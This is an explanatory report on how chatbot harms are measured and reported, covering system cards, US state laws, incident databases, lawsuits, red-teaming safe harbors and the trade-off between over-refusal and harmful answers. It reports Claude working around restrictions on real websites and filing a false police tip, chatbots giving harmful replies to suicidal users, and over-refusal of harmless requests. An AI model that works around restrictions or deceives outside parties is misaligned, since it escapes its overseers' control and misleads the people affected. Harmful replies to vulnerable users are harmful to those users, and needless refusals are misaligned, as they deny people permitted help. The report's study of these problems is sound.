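The laws require companies to report little about harmful conversations, so most of what the public knows comes from documents that companies choose to publish. The most detailed is usually the system card, a report released with a new model that describes how the developer tested it and what went wrong. OpenAI collects its cards on its Deployment Safety Hub website. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, but tests on suicide and emotional dependence remain voluntary.

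A system card can describe harmful outputs directly. In October 2025 OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of its difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Since the company picked hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower than the remaining 9%. The test result is still more informative than a count of referrals, because it gives failures as a share of a known total. But OpenAI wrote the test and decided what counted as a good answer. A card also describes the model at launch, before millions of people have spent months talking to it.

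OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report could fill that gap. The company says it will publish one every six months, starting in early 2027. Readers could compare one period with the next if OpenAI keeps its definitions the same and says when a software change has altered a count. The most useful addition would be an estimate of how often ChatGPT gives a harmful reply to a suicidal user, based on a random sample. OpenAI already has part of what it would need, because it published estimates in October 2025 of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. No law requires it to repeat those estimates or to include bad news in the new report.

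On October 9, 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published a candid but late report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

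In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). They had good reason to object, since a plausible false tip could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

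None of this involved members of the public chatting with Claude, and none of it seems to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so Anthropic could probably have chosen not to disclose it. A stricter deadline would not necessarily have produced a faster report, because the deadlines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act start when the company discovers or identifies the incident. A company that takes two months to notice a problem can still report it on time. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is the closest equivalent for a consumer chatbot, but it does not describe what happened to individual users.

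### What companies object to

Industry groups object to the new rules partly because there are so many. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. No federal law set a common standard, although the House of Representatives had passed one chatbot bill and Senate committees had approved two more.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argues that parts of Colorado's revised draft go beyond the law, are impractical, and differ needlessly from federal and other state rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Its comments also cover a separate Colorado law on automated decisions, so not every complaint is about chatbots. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, a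 grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber notes that this promise does not bind anyone later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing laws.

The request for more time is reasonable because the rules were still in draft at the end of October and are due to take effect on January 1. The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for yearly reports. California, Washington, Oregon and Hawaii ask for nearly the same number, and filing it in four places is a modest burden for a company with a billion users. Colorado's August draft would accept a report written for another state, with an appendix for anything missing. Differences over which chatbots the laws cover,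 and what those chatbots may say to children, are harder to reconcile.

NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, asked Colorado in July for flexible standards, objective safety criteria and practical ways to estimate users' ages. Its *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) presents these as protections for privacy and free expression. A count of referrals poses little risk to privacy, because the state laws bar personal details from the reports. Checking whether those referrals were correct would give Colorado a better number but could reduce users' privacy, since somebody may have to read the conversations. A small anonymized sample would be enough for that check.

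Liability is probably the main obstacle to counting harmful replies. A company that reported 4,000 conversations in which its chatbot encouraged suicide would give evidence to families suing it. Under SB 243, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that looked more carefully for failures might therefore weaken its legal position. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties if the mistake was not deliberate. Lawmakers could give chatbot companies a narrow version of this protection that stops plaintiffs from using the published count as proof of fault but still lets them obtain the chat logs for a particular death.

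Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, welcomed Colorado's decision to write detailed rules. In October they urged the state to strengthen its draft, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. EPIC is a privacy group, so its support for stronger rules suggests that safety reporting and privacy are less opposed than companies sometimes imply.

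Some parents say the wording of the Colorado law leaves too much to the companies, Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*. The law requires "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and "reasonable" measures against other harms to children. The August draft partly addresses the parents' objection by listing factors the attorney general would consider when judging what is feasible: whether competitors already use a safeguard, whether the company tested its own safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether it could have chosen not to release the chatbot.

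Companies also influence these laws before they pass. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. Such an exemption can matter more than the reporting requirements, because a company outside the definition of a chatbot operator has nothing to report. In California, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm.

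## What can outsiders learn from incident databases, lawsuits and user complaints?

Because the law requires so little reporting, outsiders learn about chatbot harms mainly from news articles, court filings and users' own accounts. Researchers often use three public databases that collect the articles: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries), and AIAAIC, an independent repository of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies".

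### How the databases choose cases

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 84% of 5,866 submissions. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and send it in.

Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and a harm that either happened or was narrowly prevented by something outside the system. The AI need not be the main cause, as long as the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Nobody can be sure of that after a suicide, so editors write "allegedly" and record the claim without judging whether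 it is true.

Editors of incident databases usually leave out wrong chatbot answers that nobody acted on. This makes sense for a record of harms, but it excludes most of the conversations that would show how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers.

For each entry, editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters, choose a date, and name the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever it harmed. They attach the source documents and add any later lawsuit over the same event to the same entry, so that one death is not counted as several incidents. The entry on the Tumbler Ridge shooting is number 1375, and it includes the full text of O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government. In the title, the editors wrote that OpenAI "Allegedly" did not alert the police. This wording is more cautious than Atherton and McGregor recommend, since O'Leary admits in the letter that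 the company made no referral.

Software does nearly all the work of compiling the OECD's database of AI incidents. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else, and keep between 10 and 30. Another model summarizes each of those using three of the articles about it. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

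The monitor listed more than 9,000 incidents by mid-2026, but some are duplicates. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Deaths linked to chatbots are especially likely to be counted more than once, because a case may make the news when a family finds the conversations, again when they sue and again when the company responds.

AIAAIC also includes controversies in which the harm is less clear, and its entries have fields for the system's purpose, the ethical issues and the consequences. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC had 2,249 entries on June 17, 2026, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. One database had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six of these incidents appeared in both. If chatbot cases overlap as little, anyone who searches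 a single database will miss many of them.

Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records whether a person had a chance to step in or whether anyone could undo the harm. For chatbots, it would also help to know how long the conversation had lasted and whether any safeguard had responded.

### Cases that never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The people who run the database then have to find the story and accept it.

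The cases outsiders learn about tend to be sudden and dramatic, reported in English, and brought forward by relatives who are willing and able to speak publicly. Outsiders seldom learn about slow harms such as emotional dependence. Even a death can go unreported. If a man who lives alone dies by suicide after weeks of confiding in a chatbot, nobody will connect the two unless someone unlocks his phone. If his sister reads the conversations but cannot face talking to a reporter, no article appears.

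A rising number of entries may therefore mean only that journalists have become more interested. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, including child safety and health, and tracks each theme's share. These shares are a reasonable measure of attention, but child safety's share could fall during a wave of stories about deepfakes even if more children were coming to harm.

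### An attempt to calculate a rate

To get beyond raw counts, Mengesha and colleagues asked about conversations in which people in the United States turned to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations each year, in 2024 and 2025, the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. This includes conversations after which the user came to no harm.

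The databases could give only a minimum count of harms. The search software initially found between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the AI Incident Database for 2025, but nearly all came from two entries about broad patterns, one of which was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Very few were harms to specific individuals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
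| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Implied share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The estimates in the lower rows start from ChatGPT's weekly users. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 18% of them were American, then scaled that figure up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For each week, they used OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

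On these numbers, harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the number of conversations in which harm could occur tripled, so the rate of harm fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating", but they give that label only a 59% probability after allowing for uncertainty.

The last step is the weakest. OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the figure of 4 million could be far too high. If the true failure rate were a tenth of the test rate, the figure for 2025 would be 400,000.

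The user numbers also cancel out. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones just gives back that rate, averaged over the year. The fall from 60% to 33% is a fall in ChatGPT's failure rate on OpenAI's own test, applied to every chatbot in the country, and none of the cases in the databases affect it.

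To calculate a real rate, each company would have to count these conversations and let someone grade a random sample. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when a harm is too private for people to report, researchers need surveys and company data instead.

### Promises and changes

Databases might still show what happens after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,705 entries from all three databases, using a language model to extract any response to the incident from one news article per entry. The model found no response in 2,803 entries. The researchers classified almost all the rest, 6,893 entries, into eight categories, and an entry could belong to several.

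Four of the categories (governance, technical safeguards, operating processes and transparency) came from an existing list of safety measures. The researchers added the other four because the news coverage included many responses that the list did not cover well.

| Added category | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory action | 34% to 45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing a system | 20% to 25% |
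| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 13% to 16% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3% to 4% |

Popchanovska and colleagues did not separate real changes from mere announcements when they recorded these responses, so we can't tell from their data what share were real. Even the entries about restricting a system include some promises, such as OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would help users think through personal problems instead of answering directly, and would remind them to take breaks.

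The method probably blurs the difference further. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 87% matched their source articles, and most of the errors left out the article's hedging or attribution. Such an omission can turn "the company said it would fix the problem" into "the company fixed the problem".

Each entry also relies on the first article linked to it, which journalists often write before the company has had time to change anything. The article on Adam Raine's death reported that OpenAI was working on easier access to emergency services, connections to trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI later introduced parental controls and Trusted Contact. A study that revisited each case after a year could check which promises companies had kept, but it would still undercount avoidance because journalists rarely cover a company that says nothing.

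### What court filings add

A lawsuit can bring out material that no database editor could get. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages and that the company failed to act. A reader of a news summary might conclude instead that OpenAI had failed to notice Adam, a problem that would need a different remedy. Before a trial, plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath.

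But a legal complaint is one side's argument. Lawyers choose the most damaging passages, and the company's answer is just as selective. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, which has made it hard for outsiders to check either version. Many cases also settle before a judge or jury weighs the evidence. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits over harm to teenagers, including the one brought by Sewell Setzer's mother.

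The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. The family has to find the conversations, and a lawyer has to think the case is worth years of work, which favors deaths over lesser injuries and probably favors young victims. Conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits. The 33 suits grouped in San Francisco are therefore almost useless for estimating how often ChatGPT fails. They are much better evidence of how it can fail, since a single authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot has written something its developer trained it not to write.

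### Complaining to the company

Most people who have a bad experience with a chatbot will never sue, but some complain. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults in November 2025 who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One said a companion on the Nomi.AI app kept steering their conversations toward an unwanted sexual fetish, and deleted it after two or three weeks. Another had nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning.

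A few of the 20 had tried to report a problem. The Nomi.AI user said that when people raised such problems in the company's forums, the lead developer suggested they had prompted the behavior themselves. The user also said the company deleted critical posts and blocked the people who wrote them. A Replika user got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. A ChatGPT user felt punished when OpenAI's safety system changed the chatbot's tone, and filed a complaint under the Americans with Disabilities Act. OpenAI had not replied more than a month later.

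The Nomi.AI user wanted a stricter chatbot, while the ChatGPT user wanted a less intrusive one. A company trying to set its guardrails well would want to hear from both.

These interviews are thin evidence about how companies usually behave. The participants were unpaid volunteers from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, and Eom and colleagues deliberately took their accounts as given and did not ask the companies for theirs. But the interviews help explain why so few complaints reach the public record. Database editors cannot find a forum post that has been deleted, and shame also keeps people quiet. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion, took it down within two hours because of the abuse, and reported receiving death threats. Someone who expects that reaction is unlikely to describe a worse experience under their own name.

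### Lessons from aviation and medicine

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on a theory that severe accidents become inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, however carefully people test them beforehand. If that applies to chatbots, it matters a great deal how quickly developers learn from their own and each other's failures.

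Aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share warnings about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

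In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, and NASA set up the confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their mistakes and near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes identifying details, adds the reports to a public database and warns the industry about urgent hazards. Reporting is voluntary, but doing so within ten days usually protects a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

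Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which is modeled partly on aviation's incident reporting. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the decline, and nobody can say exactly how much confidential incident reports contributed.

Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but few do. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

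Even such incomplete reports can be enough to signal a danger. By July 1999, American officials had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Eleven of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. That was fewer than the 14 to 16 cases that chance alone would have produced in that week after about 1.5 million doses, but officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. They suspended the vaccine and compared sick infants with healthy ones. The comparison confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

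That reasoning depended on knowing how many doses were given and how common the blockage normally is. Chatbot companies know how many conversations they host but do not have to publish the number. A vaccine also stays the same from month to month, whereas OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT overnight and keep the name. Two reports a month apart may therefore concern different products.

Chatbot incidents also lack reliable witnesses. A pilot knows when an approach went wrong, and a doctor examines the patient afterward, but a chatbot user's own judgment may have failed, or the user may have died. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is probably the company reviewer who dismissed a flag and later learned what the user did. That reviewer has no equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A confidential channel for safety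 staff, run by a body that cannot fine or sue anyone, would be fairly cheap to try.

### Reporting flaws before anyone is hurt

Independent researchers can look for dangerous behavior without waiting for an incident. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had testers pose as vulnerable adolescents, and ChatGPT gave them detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders. Such testing can break a company's terms of service, since it may involve lying about age or getting around safeguards. The researcher risks losing the account and possibly being sued.

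*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to ban or sue people who do such research in good faith. A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and another group of colleagues, set out what should happen to the findings. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, companies would run programs to receive the reports, and shared infrastructure would pass them to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure addresses the problem that United and TWA had. A trick that gets harmful advice out of one chatbot often works on others, and researchers currently have to contact each company separately.

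A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so some researchers want legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which copyright law does not govern. Legislators would therefore have to address the companies' terms of service directly.

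The main objection to a safe harbor is that someone who wants bomb instructions could claim to be a researcher. Rules of conduct reduce this risk if they require people to register their test accounts, stop once they have demonstrated the flaw, and report it privately before publishing. But private reporting means that parents are not told about a flaw in the chatbot their child uses while the company works on a fix. Security researchers commonly give companies about 90 days before publishing. That seems long for a flaw that puts children at risk and that a company might fix by rewriting the model's instructions.

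Parents and teachers find flaws too, and they are unlikely to fill in a form designed for researchers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. It also proposes a government agency to investigate AI incidents and make safety recommendations. If such an agency could demand chat logs, as crash investigators can demand flight recorders, it would not have to rely on the excerpts that companies and plaintiffs choose.

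### What a useful report would contain

The table shows the fields a good chatbot incident report would need, using Tumbler Ridge as the example. The details come from O'Leary's letter, the police and the press.

| Field | Tumbler Ridge | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The former user allegedly killed eight people on February 10, 2026 | Yes |
| Product and model version | ChatGPT, version not disclosed | Yes |
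| User | 18 at the time of the killings | Age range only |
| What the user wrote | Scenarios of gun violence, according to press reports | Summary |
| What the chatbot replied | Allegedly, a vivid account of a shotgun's effect in a classroom | Edited extracts |
| Detection | Automated flag, then human review | Yes |
| Decision and reason | Account banned in June 2025, with no police referral because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" | Yes |
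| Time from flag to decision | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Safeguard that failed | OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed a second account | Yes, without technical details |
| Evidence of cause | Unclear whether the replies contributed or a referral would have prevented the attack | Yes |
| Changes made | Looser criteria for police referrals | Yes |
| Changes promised | A direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users | Yes, with a date for checking |
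| Denominator | Number of accounts flagged, reviewed and banned for violence in the same period not disclosed | Yes |

OpenAI could probably supply the missing version, time and denominator (the number of users banned) from its own records without revealing private information about any user. The denominator matters most, because overlooking one user who later kills someone is a much worse mistake among five banned users than among 5,000.

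The rows about the conversation are harder to publish. Removing a name may not protect anyone in a place like Tumbler Ridge, which has about 2,400 residents, because neighbors can sometimes identify a person from an age and a month. A public report about someone who survived a suicide attempt might have to give only a country, an age range and a three-month period. Conversations also describe parents, partners and friends who never agreed to appear in them. Details of a suicide method can lead others to copy it.

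Atherton and McGregor advise editors to name a harmed person only when it is appropriate and materially useful, and to take extra care with minors. A company could follow the same rule in its public reports and give investigators a fuller version in confidence. For people whom reviewers wrongly suspected, it should probably publish only totals, since readers could recognize someone even from an anonymous account. The company would also have to edit the chatbot's replies, because they often repeat what the user has confided.

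## Does blocking more harmful answers mean refusing more harmless requests?

Stricter guardrails act earlier than reviewers or incident reports because they change the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. They also affect many more people, since nearly everyone who raises a sensitive subject has a harmless reason. A nurse might ask about lethal doses, a novelist about poisons, or a widow about the drugs her husband was taking when he died. If a safer chatbot refuses to answer these people, no incident database records the harm to them.

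That depends on how the company makes the chatbot stricter. If it sets the same software to refuse more readily, the chatbot will nearly always refuse more harmless requests too. Software that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can block more harmful answers while refusing fewer harmless requests. The leading models have improved so much at this that they rarely refuse a harmless question themselves, though the filters that companies put around them sometimes block one.

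### Where refusals come from

The oldest method is to train a model on many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal to imitate. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,000 such pairs mixed with 20,000 ordinary questions and answers. Two models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the third refused more than 75%. But they also rejected over 20% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

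The training pairs don't indicate which part of a request made it harmful, so the model learns to react to the wording as well as the intent. For example, a programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a reply to this question from Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, which declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

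Lu and colleagues describe this spillover mathematically. When training makes a model more likely to refuse one request, *x*, it also changes the chance that the model refuses another request, *x′*, roughly in proportion to how similar the model treats the two as being:

change in P(refusal | *x′*) ∝ K(*x′*, *x*)

K measures how much training on one request would change the model's response to another. Lu and colleagues found that K stayed high throughout training for harmful requests paired with harmless ones that sounded similar, so refusals of both rose together. Even for ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% partway through training.

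In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the wording that leads models to refuse harmless requests. Their example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. A model that learns to refuse this request also learns to associate refusal with harmless phrases in it, such as "create a video" and "can you help me". They call such wording a refusal trigger. To test the idea, they had another model remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

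Before safety training, their model refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training lowered the refusal rate only to 71%. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the originals less.

With a classifier, the company instead chooses the risk score above which the product blocks a message or reply. Staff can change this threshold without retraining anything, so they can quickly tighten a chatbot after a bad incident.

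OpenAI introduced a third approach, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It focuses on whether the model's answer is safe, whereas refusal training focuses on the request. Graders score each practice answer for safety and usefulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't useful. The model therefore learns to give the most useful answer that stays within the safety rules. If someone asks how much current it takes to set off a firework, it might explain how to handle fireworks safely and refer them to the manufacturer's instructions, but leave out figures that could also be used to set off a bomb.

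This approach suits conversations about suicide, because "I can't help with that" is a poor answer to someone who has just said they want to die. But it makes refusals harder to count, since an answer that leaves out one crucial detail is neither a refusal nor full compliance.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Researchers measure the two kinds of error separately:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

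harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered harmfully ÷ all harmful requests

The rate of harmful answers is measured on harmful requests and the rate of mistaken refusals on harmless ones, so one can fall without the other rising. Any trade-off comes from the software's inability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

In this made-up example, a company tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the product blocks those that score at or above a chosen threshold. The chatbot answers the rest, and every harmful request that gets through receives a harmful answer. The company then tries a better classifier on the same requests.

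| Threshold | Old classifier: harmless requests blocked | Old classifier: harmful requests answered | Better classifier: harmless requests blocked | Better classifier: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 (2%) | 50 (50%) | 5 (0.5%) | 25 (25%) |
| 50 | 100 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 30 (3%) | 8 (8%) |
| 25 | 300 (30%) | 5 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 2 (2%) |

With the old classifier, lowering the threshold from 75 to 25 prevents 45 harmful answers but blocks another 280 harmless requests. The better classifier allows fewer harmful answers and blocks fewer harmless requests at every threshold, though lowering its threshold still blocks more of both.

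A company might install the better classifier and lower the threshold from 50 to 25 on the same day. Its harmful compliance rate would fall from 20% to 2%, and its over-refusal rate would stay at 10%. The stricter threshold would still cause extra refusals of harmless requests, but the unchanged rate would hide them. If the company had left the threshold at 50, the over-refusal rate would have fallen to 3%.

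### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates for 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They published the results in May 2026. They used four benchmarks:

- OR-Bench, mostly requests that sound harmful but aren't;
- XSTest, which matches safe questions with similar unsafe ones;
- ToxiGen, which has hateful and harmless statements about various groups;
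- BOLD, which has mostly harmless prompts about people, based on Wikipedia.

The models gave more than 7.1 million responses. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also acted as judges and labeled each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are five of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 11.12% | 0.30% |
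| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no linear relationship. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B look like opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that essentially nothing can be learned from a model's refusal rate about how it handles harmful requests.

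That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. The OR-Bench results for 19 of the models give a correlation of −0.02 when Airavata is included and about −0.41 when it is excluded. With so few models, −0.41 could be due to chance, but it would fit with more cautious models refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless.

Even a zero correlation between the two error rates across models would not show that a company can make its chatbot stricter without it refusing more harmless requests. Skilled drivers may drive faster than nervous ones, so speed and crashes could be uncorrelated across drivers, even though each driver would be more likely to crash by speeding up. Similarly, a more skilled model tends to make fewer errors of both kinds, while a more cautious one tends to answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. These effects can cancel out when models are compared.

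Comparing closely related models is more informative, and the audit has examples with and without a trade-off. From Qwen-1.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-7B, compliance with harmful requests on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, while over-refusal stayed at about 0.8%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama-3-8B (0.26% against 11.12%) but complied with more harmful ones (4.36% against 0.30%). The difference between the Llama models also weakens the audit's claim that models from the same family behave alike.

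### Uneven treatment of different groups

A model's average refusal rate can hide large differences between prompts about different groups. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. In one test, Llama-3-8B declined to reply to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

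Raw refusal rates can be misleading when comparing groups. If a benchmark contains more hateful prompts about one group than another, models will refuse more prompts about that group even if they treat every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's refusal rate as if all groups had the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts. The adjustment changed the rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

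The audit also concludes that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Its most striking evidence is that Airavata complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group, but Airavata did badly on nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied most often with prompts about Jewish people (0.59%), and Llama-3.1-8B complied more often with prompts about women (0.20%) than about Muslims (0.04%), though both rates were close to zero. The audit provides good evidence that these models treat groups unequally, but weaker evidence that they always protect disabled people least.

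### Today's leading models

Most of the audited models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Al Hasan and Biswas tested them only in English and did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports how often several recent models answered harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Anthropic used single requests in seven languages, covering 16 subjects in its usage policy. It tested each model with and without the standing instructions used on the claude.ai website. Harmful compliance in the table is 100% minus the share of responses that Anthropic graded harmless.

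| Model | Harmful compliance, model alone | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, model alone | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

This table is better evidence about tightening guardrails than the audit, because each row compares a model with itself. For all four models, the claude.ai instructions reduced harmful answers and increased needless refusals, but both rates are low. The Fable rates are one release old, since Anthropic launched that model's successor on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

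For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevented about 4.9 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added about 0.3 refusals per 100 harmless ones. But harmless requests are much more common. If people sent 100 harmless requests on these subjects for every harmful one, the instructions would cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented, or nearly 40 for Sonnet 5. Whether that is worth it depends on the subject, because a needless refusal matters far more to a parent asking whether their child has swallowed something poisonous than to someone who wants a joke.

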